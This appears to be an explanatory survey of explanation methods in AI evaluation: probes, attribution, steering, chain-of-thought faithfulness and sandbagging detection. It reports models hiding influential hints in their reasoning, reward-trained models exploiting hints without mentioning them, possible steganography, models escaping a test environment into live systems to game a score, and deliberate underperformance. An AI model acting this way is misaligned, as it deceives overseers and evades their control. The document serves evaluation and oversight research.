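# Explanation methods in AI model evaluation: judging capabilities, diagnosing harm and assigning accountability

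## Explanations and model evaluation: the basic ideas

An explanation method is a technique for finding out why an AI model produced the output it did. Some methods work from outside the model, changing an input and recording how the output changes. Others examine the numbers the model computes along the way or the data developers used to train it. People need these methods because developers choose how a large language model learns but do not write down what it learns, so there is no readable program to consult when it does something surprising or harmful.

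The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) names three uses for explanation methods: evaluating capabilities, diagnosing harms, and determining accountability when a system causes harm. A group of 96 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio wrote the report with the support of governments that had met at Bletchley Park in 2023. They counted explanation methods as a useful part of the "model evaluation toolbox", but added that the methods give "only a partial understanding", depend on significant assumptions, and still need research to show how useful they are in practice.

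For the three uses in that paragraph, Bengio cited work from 2021 and 2022 on individuals' rights against opaque algorithms, the technical and ethical sides of explainability, and patients' right to contest an AI diagnosis. The list of uses therefore comes mostly from writing about people subject to automated decisions. The experts left open whether the same methods help a laboratory or a regulator judge a large language model.

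### Evaluating a model

Model evaluation means gathering structured evidence about what a model does and how far people can rely on it. Here, a model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the product around it, including the interface, content filters and tools.

Most evaluation is behavioural testing, in which the evaluator chooses inputs and judges only the outputs. The most common form is the benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes a benchmark that grades models by the length of the software tasks they reliably complete, from questions that take a professional seconds to protocols that take hours. In red-teaming, another form of behavioural testing, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

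Evaluators want to know what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). The two can easily differ. For example, a model may be able to write a persuasive fraudulent email but refuse nearly every request for one. The expected harm depends on both capabilities and propensities.

Testers see only the behaviour they manage to draw out of a model, so the worst they find is a lower bound on the worst it could produce. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. They also cite OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which failed to catch excessive sycophancy (flattery and easy agreement) in its model GPT-4o. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

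None of this proves that explanations would help, since more and better tests might work just as well. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives a reason to look further. Two models can give the same answers to every test question but compute them differently, one using a rule that holds generally and the other using a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. An evaluator cannot tell from the test scores which of the two models they are testing.

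The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. The researchers still found the fault without inspecting the models' internals, by examining outputs once they had thought of the right questions to ask.

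### What counts as an explanation

Here, an explanation is an account of why a model produced a given output or kind of output. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually determined the output, but an unfaithful one can still convince a reader.

Explaining one output is a smaller task than understanding a whole model, and a very simple model shows the difference. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, uses a scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Researchers trained it on the same data as commercial risk tools and got similar accuracy. Its five factors are built from three features: age at release, number of prior arrests, and any prior arrest for a misdemeanour. Anyone can read the entire model in a minute and see that it doesn't use race or sex.

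The scorecard predicts no further arrest for a 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour. One explanation is that the model gave weight to her being over 24 and having fewer than five arrests. Another is that the prediction would have flipped if she had been 23, or if she had had 11 arrests. Both are correct, but they give different information. Neither explains why the dividing line falls at 24, which depends on the learning procedure and the data.

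A large language model has no scorecard that shows how it produces its outputs. Researchers can train a small, readable model to imitate it and study the imitation, but the two may work differently. For example, an imitation of a commercial risk tool could rely on sex even if the original did not. People therefore mostly have explanations of single outputs, though they would like explanations that cover more of a model's behavior. An explanation of one decision may be enough for a person refused parole, but an evaluator deciding whether to release a model needs to know about its future outputs. Explanations of past outputs support conclusions about future ones only if the same causes continue to operate.

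### The families of methods

Suppose a language model sorts job applications and rejects one from a woman who spent two years out of work. If she asks why, each family of explanation methods produces a different kind of answer.

Feature attribution divides responsibility for the output among the parts of the input. In the simplest version, the contribution of part *i* is f(x) − f(x without *i*), where f(x) is the model's score for the whole application. Other versions use gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in each part. The result might assign most of the rejection to the line about the two-year gap, but it would not show how the model used that line.

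A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have accepted the applicant if the gap had been six months. Evaluators find these explanations by searching through altered inputs. Usually several changes would have worked, and a shorter gap may be only one of them.

The easiest method is to ask the model. A self-explanation is the model's own account of its output, given either in reply to a question or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. In this example, the self-explanation might be that the applicant lacked recent experience. Bengio warned in 2025 that simply asking can produce misleading answers.

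The remaining methods need more than inputs and outputs. As a model processes an application, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict one piece of information from them. An evaluator could record the activations for thousands of applications with the names removed, label each application with the applicant's sex, and train a probe on the result. If the probe then predicts sex well for new applications, the activations carry information about sex, though the model may not use it.

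A probe can detect only what the evaluator thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to overcome this limit. Single units in a network are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so the autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations as a sum, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given input. People or other language models then try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it. For the rejected application, one active feature might be something like "interrupted career". Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way, but Barez and colleagues caution that many may have no causal effect on what the model does.

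Steering tests whether information represented in a model affects its behaviour. The evaluator adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, and observes whether the behaviour changes. If removing the direction that represents an applicant's sex alters which applications the model rejects, that is evidence that the information mattered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because changing a behaviour is much easier than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it.

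Training-data attribution examines the training data instead of the application, and tries to identify which examples contributed to the output. Some tools search the training data for passages that match the output word for word. Others use gradients to estimate how the model would have differed if a given example had carried more or less weight in training. The source might be a batch of old hiring manuals that describe any employment gap as a warning sign. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers increasingly combine this method with internal analysis, using the internal analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and the data search to check that idea.

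### Who can use which method

The access a developer grants limits which methods an evaluator can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts this access into levels. With black-box access, auditors send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access gives auditors full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), activations and gradients, and lets them train it further. De facto white-box access falls between grey-box and white-box access. It lets auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

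Outside-the-box access is different in kind. It covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Someone with every weight of a model may still have no idea what data went into it, and for that reason the table in which Casper and colleagues match techniques to access gives data evaluation to outside-the-box access alone. Their table lists auditing techniques, so fitting the explanation families to it takes a little interpretation:

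| Family | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution by altering inputs | Black-box |
| Feature attribution by gradients | De facto white-box |
| Counterfactual explanations | Black-box |
| Self-explanations | Black-box, if the developer shows the reasoning text |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | De facto white-box |
| Steering | De facto white-box |
| Training-data attribution by text search | Outside-the-box (the training data) |
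| Training-data attribution by gradients | Outside-the-box plus de facto white-box |

Probes are a borderline case. They only read activations, and a generous grey-box arrangement could supply those.

According to Casper and colleagues, as of January 2024 outside auditors of proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a few documents such as model cards, which are short public summaries of a model. This limited them to explanation methods that Casper and colleagues considered often unreliable. Developers had reasons to withhold deeper access, mainly the risk that a model or a trade secret would leak, and some disputed that such access was worth having. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and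 colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

Researchers have since come to agree with them. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus was describing a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access to models and organisations allows more scrutiny. It also noted that the secure auditing arrangements in use lagged behind what was technically possible.

### How the official assessment has moved

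The 2025 paragraph treated explanation methods as one group and described them as useful in principle. The 2026 statements cover only methods that interpret a model's internals, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and compare them with the alternatives.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that such methods are "currently not common or known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques", and reported significant debate among experts about their promise. They also noted that the AI company Anthropic had begun in 2025 to analyse model internals to study how its models represented their own situation and "intent". An earlier proof of concept, they added, had shown that tools of this kind could help evaluators identify harmful behaviour. They were more positive about chain-of-thought monitoring, which they considered an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning. But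 they warned that it can be unreliable and that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

Five months later, in the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues reported that some leading developers were using interpretability to monitor models in operation and to supplement alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. They were no more confident than before about the value of these uses. They found it unclear how broadly useful the newer techniques are, or whether they can compete with simple baselines, including ones that only need to query the model.

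These verdicts come from an overlapping circle of experts, so it is safer to read them as one group revising its view than as independent judgements. Bengio had a leading role in all the documents, and Stephen Casper, first author of the paper on access, belonged to the writing group of both Safety Reports and was a lead writer of the Consensus. The group mainly revised its account of practice, to reflect that a research tool had entered some developers' evaluations. It still doubted the methods' usefulness, but its question became more specific. In 2025 the experts asked for evidence that the methods were useful, and by 2026 they were asking about marginal value, meaning what a tool adds to the result an evaluator would have reached without it.

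Researchers who work on model internals have expressed a similar doubt. Barez and colleagues observed in their survey that many studies in their field assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, an assumption they called "largely untested".

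## Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can add to a test result only if it is correct, and people usually cannot judge that by looking at it. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird", and an explanation method produces a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly decided the label. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, uses a case like this to show why inspection fails. A heatmap centred on the bird may mean that the classifier is sound and the heatmap is accurate. It may also mean that the classifier relies on the sky and a faulty method highlighted the bird anyway. If the heatmap covers the sky, either the classifier or the method could be at fault.

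### Faithfulness and neighbouring properties

A faithful explanation matches what determined the output, while a plausible one convinces a reader but may not be faithful. In the earlier example of the rejected job application, the model might have rejected the applicant mainly for the two-year gap and partly for her degree. If so, an explanation that it rejected her for lacking leadership experience would sound reasonable to most recruiters but would be false.

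"The gap counted against her" is faithful but incomplete, because it doesn't say how much the gap counted. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for. A method is stable if it gives the same explanation after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a slight rewording of the application. Stability doesn't guarantee truth, since a method that always identifies the last line of the page as the cause is also stable.

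Barez and colleagues turn these distinctions into a framework for grading claims about a model's internals. It has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the real effects of the parts? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which altering the parts has a noticeable effect |
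| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost when the evaluator disables them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in how accurately people predict the model's behaviour |

Most of these measures rest on one quantity, the effect of an intervention. Let M be a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model leans towards rejection, and let S be the part of the model that supposedly produces it. The evaluator replaces the activations of S with reference values, lets the rest of the computation run normally, and records the change:

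s(S, x) = M(model on input x) − M(model on x with S replaced)

If an attribution method is faithful, the parts to which it gives high scores are the parts with large values of s.

Loss recovery is one measure of completeness for a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of features. The evaluator feeds the rewritten activations back into the model and checks how much of its performance remains. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 6.0 when the evaluator wipes out the activations, and 2.4 with the rewritten ones. The recovery is (2.4 − 6.0) / (2.0 − 6.0) = 0.9, so the features preserve most of the information the model uses for its predictions. Loss recovery doesn't measure whether the features are named correctly.

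Causal validity is the most demanding dimension. To test necessity, the evaluator disables S and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, the evaluator disables everything except S and measures how much remains. To test specificity, the evaluator also tracks other behaviours and measures what share of the total effect falls on the target behaviour. If disabling a direction stops the model rejecting people with career gaps, but also makes it accept every other applicant, the direction is necessary for rejecting people with career gaps but not specific to that behaviour.

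The human interpretability measure compares how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. It is stricter than plausibility because a convincing but false explanation should lower the score.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five dimensions and to compare every result with simple baselines, such as random directions or random sets of the same number of parts. They write that many studies in their field omit these comparisons and choose examples on which the method works well. They concede that the thresholds for success lack a theoretical basis and that testing on all five dimensions takes many resources, possibly too many for large studies.

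### Two defensible answers to one question

Attribution methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. A small example with the Shapley value shows how. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players, and it later became a common basis for feature attribution, with inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The credit for input i is

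φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in S. In words, reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when i appears, and average over every possible order. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

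φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and its output equals A. B always has the same value as A, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1. The expected output without knowing the inputs is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to attribute to the inputs.

The formula doesn't specify what output to expect when B is known and A is not. The version usually called interventional fixes B at 1 and draws A from its overall distribution, ignoring the link between A and B. A is then 1 only half the time, so v(B) = 0.5. The conditional version keeps the link, so A must be 1 when B is 1, and v(B) = 1.

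| Version | v(nothing) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interventional credits are true to the computation, because the model never reads B and changing B alone would never change the output. However, calculating them requires running the model on the pair A = 0, B = 1, which never occurs. This is harmless in a model this simple, but a complicated model may give erratic outputs for inputs unlike its training data, and the credits would then partly reflect those outputs.

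The conditional credits depend only on cases that occur, and they correctly reflect that B reveals the output. But a second model whose output equals B would get the same credits, 0.25 each, even though it uses a different input. The credits therefore describe how the output varies across real cases but cannot show which input the model uses.

Suppose an output of 1 means a refused loan, A records an innocuous-looking fact about the applicant's banking history, and B marks a postcode whose residents are nearly all of one race. Under the interventional version, the lender can truthfully report that the postcode had no influence, even though the model refuses everyone who lives there. The conditional version gives the postcode half the credit. A lender free to choose between them has an obvious reason to publish the interventional result. An engineer checking whether the model uses postcodes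 needs the interventional number. A regulator concerned with who is refused will find the conditional number more informative, but neither number is enough to determine whether the lender broke the law.

Any method that assigns one number to each input has difficulty when inputs matter jointly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives the example of someone who calls a creature a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A list of weights could attribute this belief wholly to the legs, wholly to the wings, or weakly to both, but it could not show that the two conditions must hold together.

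### Tests of faithfulness

Checking an explanation directly would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning, which would make the explanation unnecessary, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the automatic measures of explanation quality in the literature into 41 groups, which cover qualities such as simplicity and consistency as well as faithfulness.

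One of the easiest tests to run dates from 2018. Julius Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers, replaced their weights with random numbers layer by layer, and produced new heatmaps at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap ought to change. With some popular methods it barely changed, and the heatmaps still traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. This explains how a faulty method could highlight the bird in the photograph. Failing this test nearly disqualifies a method, but passing it proves little, because a heatmap can change and still be wrong both before and after.

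A more direct test is to remove or alter the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give an example that also shows how easily such a test can mislead. They asked DeepSeek-14B, a language model with downloadable weights, whether pieces of code contained security flaws. Then they fed the model's reasoning back to it and trained probes on its activations to predict whether the reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But simple classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the words the model had just read.

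So Li and colleagues intervened on the direction in the activations that their probe associated with identifying a vulnerability. They held the model's activity along it at an average value while the model worked through 59 cases, and the verdict changed in 15 of them. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain these changes, because two runs without any intervention had produced identical texts. But doing the same with five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts each. Interfering with the model almost anywhere alters some answers, and the extra effect of the chosen direction was modest (p = 0.051). The evidence was a little better for an effect on the reasoning itself, where the intervention removed the identification step in 13 of the 27 cases that originally contained it (p = 0.034).

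A failed search for a mechanism is also hard to interpret. In a second study, the same researchers gave models a hint attributed to an authority, which changed some of their answers. They then tried seven internal analyses to find a compact mechanism behind the change, and none succeeded. They point out that a mechanism may still exist, because the computation could be spread across the network or the methods could have missed it.

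Researchers can also check whether different methods agree, and often they don't. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which explanation methods gave conflicting accounts of the same model on the same case. The example with A and B shows why methods can conflict without either being wrong, so disagreement is mainly useful as a reason to check whether the methods measure the same thing. Agreement isn't reassuring by itself either, since two heatmap methods that both behave like edge detectors will agree very well.

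### What models leave out of their own explanations

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

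Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in 2025. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model changed its answer when given the hint, they treated the hint as a cause and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata, and information the model should not have had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. When the researchers trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

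Those figures describe two models. Young tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also differed between kinds of hint and was only 35.5% for "consistency" hints, compared with 53.9% for a user's suggestion.

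It would be rash to conclude that faithfulness improved between 2025 and 2026. The measured rate depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints from a user, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Differences of a few points between models on this test therefore mean very little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too wide for differences in classification to explain.

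A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the thinking text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%, and in 11.8% the hint appeared in neither place. Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

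### Whether self-explanations help prediction

Hint tests can only detect when a model's explanation leaves out a hint that the model used. If a model ignores hints, the tests have nothing to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and proposes instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs.

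Their experiment gave 18 models short profiles and asked yes-or-no questions about them, for instance whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer for a second profile, taken from the same data and differing in at most two features. They predicted once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

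NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an observer of their answers lacks.

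But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were swapped.

This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations carry real information, but it comes from simple profiles with yes-or-no answers. Predictive value is also a looser standard than faithfulness as defined here, because a model could describe its usual habits accurately without describing the process behind a particular answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It reports that probes of a model's internal activity, applied before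 the model had written any reasoning, predicted hint use as accurately as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought. In such cases, much of what determined the answer seems to be in place before the explanation begins.

### Chains of thought in late 2026

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

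- **Rationalisation after the fact.** The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Hint tests look for this.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs the extra computation it performs while writing, but the words don't describe that computation. Evaluators delete or corrupt parts of the text and see whether performance falls as it should.
- **Steganography.** The exact wording carries hidden information. Evaluators paraphrase the text, keeping its apparent meaning, and see whether performance drops.

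As of mid-October 2026, no leading developer had reported results for all three. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but measure faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness results in its safety framework reports.

The most detailed recent disclosure, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), reported that the new model's chains of thought were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators had Astra perform tasks while a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed Astra's answer or whether Astra was cheating on a coding task. The monitor saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or both. When it saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

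Much of the decline occurred because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, and sometimes almost empty. When they were longer, the gap mostly closed, but not on every kind of task. In one set of health questions, OpenAI planted a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers even though the chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of it. However, Astra's final answers to those questions disclosed the use of the opinion more often than Sol's did.

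OpenAI also measured how well models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments) long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Davies and Bearman note that a model probably needs this control to misrepresent something deliberately in its reasoning, though having it doesn't mean the model is doing so. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography (hiding information in ordinary-looking text).

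Other developers' results are mixed. After adjusting for length, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 4 Argon no better at such control than an earlier Gemini model. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, though less in the more powerful ones.

OpenAI's main tests measure monitorability, or whether a monitor can detect a given behaviour. Li and colleagues warn against treating that as a measure of faithfulness. In their study of security flaws, they gave a jury of three language models the code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. The jury graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It matched human graders 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing "correct". Faithful reasoning would not have improved the jury's grading, because the jury already had the correct answer to compare against.

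In one study of hints from an authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even that the monitor needed to read it.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. She reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere. If a simple rule agrees with an opaque model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model on the other 10%, and a person relying on the rule can't tell whether their own case is one of them. In a 2021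 survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues complain that reviews of the field routinely confuse explaining a black box with designing a model that people can understand.

The argument is strongest where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, as with the five-factor scorecard for released prisoners. A court that uses the scorecard loses little accuracy and no longer needs to wonder whether an explanation is true of the model.

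As a claim about all explanations, however, it conflates faithfulness with completeness. The statement "Without the two-year gap, the model would have accepted this application" can be exactly true, and anyone able to query the model can check it by resubmitting the application without the gap. The statement is much shorter than the model and leaves nearly everything about the model unexplained, but those omissions don't make it false.

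Mittelstadt and colleagues defend approximate explanations on similar grounds, comparing them to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Within a known domain, people can use a simplified model of an AI system to answer "what if" questions and learn how to get a different result. But the user has to know where that domain ends, and in 2019 Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers generally avoided testing where their approximations stopped working. They add that an accurate explanation of one decision is not evidence that the model is trustworthy overall.

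This reply is more useful to the job applicant than to an evaluator deciding whether to release a language model. The evaluator cannot use Rudin's remedy either, because no readable model can yet do what a large language model does. Barez and colleagues cover attempts to train networks that are easier to read, for instance by forcing most of their weights to zero. Until such work produces a usable substitute, evaluators will have to rely on partial explanations and check which inputs each one holds for.

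## What explanations can show about a model's capabilities

A capability is something a model can do when people draw it out properly. A test score records how often the model succeeded on one set of questions, asked in one way. Evaluators want to know about the capability, but they measure the score and have to infer the rest. With A for the share of answers a model gets right, the difference looks like this:

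score = A(the test questions, one method of asking)

capability = the highest A(all questions of that kind, m) over every method m the evaluator counts as fair

A method of asking might be a prompt, a set of worked examples or a little extra training. The method is not fair if it uses so much extra training that the model may learn the skill during the evaluation. A score may be too high if the model saw the test questions during training, because it may recall the answers and will do worse on other questions of the same kind. The score will be too low if the prompt is poor or the model holds back.

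Some evaluators complained in 2026 that they could learn nothing about causes from scores alone. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, describe how OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test that July escaped their closed test environment and got into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One analysis concluded that the models had broken the rules of the task to get a higher score. Someone who saw only the score from such a run would not know whether the model had solved the problems or bypassed them.

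The complaint is fair about a single score but less fair about behavioural testing as a whole, because an evaluator who changes one thing and compares the two scores learns something about causes.

### The argument from internal representations

Casper and colleagues argue that a model's internals can help establish whether it has a capability. Their example is a chat model that may slant its answers towards the politics of its user, a form of sycophancy. An auditor with only the outputs can collect conversations and look for slanted answers, but finding none leaves open what the model would do in other conversations. An auditor with the activations can train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. The argument then runs:

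1. To adapt its answers to the user's politics, the model must carry information about them in its activations.
2. If the activations carry that information, a classifier can read it from them.
3. No classifier can read it.
4. Therefore the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

Casper and colleagues call such a result "stronger evidence" that the model will reliably avoid this kind of sycophancy. They don't call it proof, because the premises don't guarantee that it will.

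The claim that the model must carry the information is nearly certain, because a prompt can affect the answer only through the activations. The auditor needs to look for the information at the point where the model is about to write its answer. If the user writes "I'm a conservative", the activations at the word "conservative" will always reveal it, whatever the model does next. Checking one layer just before the answer isn't enough, because information missing at one layer can arrive from earlier words at the next.

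A classifier may not be able to read everything the activations carry. A logistic-regression probe works when the information lies along one direction in the activations, but it can miss information stored as a combination of several features. Even when a single direction is enough, the probe may use the wrong one. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) found that different kinds of deliberate underperformance lay along nearly unrelated directions, so a probe fitted to one kind could miss another.

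The auditor also can show only that the classifiers they tried failed on the conversations they used, not that no classifier works. Users may reveal their politics by mentioning a church or a favourite podcast, and a probe trained on open declarations might miss those cues. A negative probe result therefore has to be extrapolated from a sample, just like a clean set of transcripts. But the probe is more sensitive, because it can find information that hasn't yet changed any answer in the sample.

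The argument is weaker as evidence that a capability is present. The model may hold the information without using it. A probe that reads the right answer to a chemistry question from the activations also doesn't show that the model could carry out the procedure.

### Controls and interventions

A more flexible classifier can read information in more forms, but it may also learn the task by itself from superficial clues. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task. Suppose the users in the auditor's conversations reveal their politics in one of forty stock phrases. The auditor gives each phrase a label by tossing a coin and trains a second probe to predict those meaningless labels. The measure of interest is

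selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the coin-toss labels

If the probe scores 95% on politics and 92% on the coin-toss labels, it has mostly memorized phrases. If it scores 95% on politics but only 55% on the coin-toss labels, the activations probably do group users by politics.

The auditor also needs harmless models for comparison. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell an underperforming model from its original version. The probe then flagged 99% of the examples from harmless models that, like the underperforming one, had received extra training.

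To learn whether the model uses the information, the auditor can turn to steering. Tan and colleagues and Le and colleagues both steer with an edit that changes one number and leaves the rest of the activations alone:

h′ = h + (t − h·v) v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction of length one, and h·v is the activations' position along v. The edit moves this position to a chosen value t. In the example, v would be the direction that separates conservative from liberal users, and t would be the average position for liberals. If the model then answers a conservative user as it would a liberal one, the direction influences the answer.

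This doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such an edit changed the output even though the unedited model didn't use that direction. Edits along random directions again serve as a baseline.

### What one probe reading is worth

Even a good probe's results can be easy to misinterpret. In an invented example, one model in ten has a hidden capability, and a probe detects 80% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the probe correctly flags 80 of the 100 with a hidden capability and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

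P(hidden | flagged) = 80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

P(hidden | not flagged) = 20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2%

A flag raises the probability that a model has a hidden capability from 10% to 47%, so a flagged model is still slightly more likely not to have one. A clear reading lowers the probability to about 2.5%, which could still be too high if the capability is helping someone build a weapon.

The results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The probe below always catches 80% of the models that hide a capability:

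| Models that hide a capability | Others wrongly flagged | Chance of a hidden capability if flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

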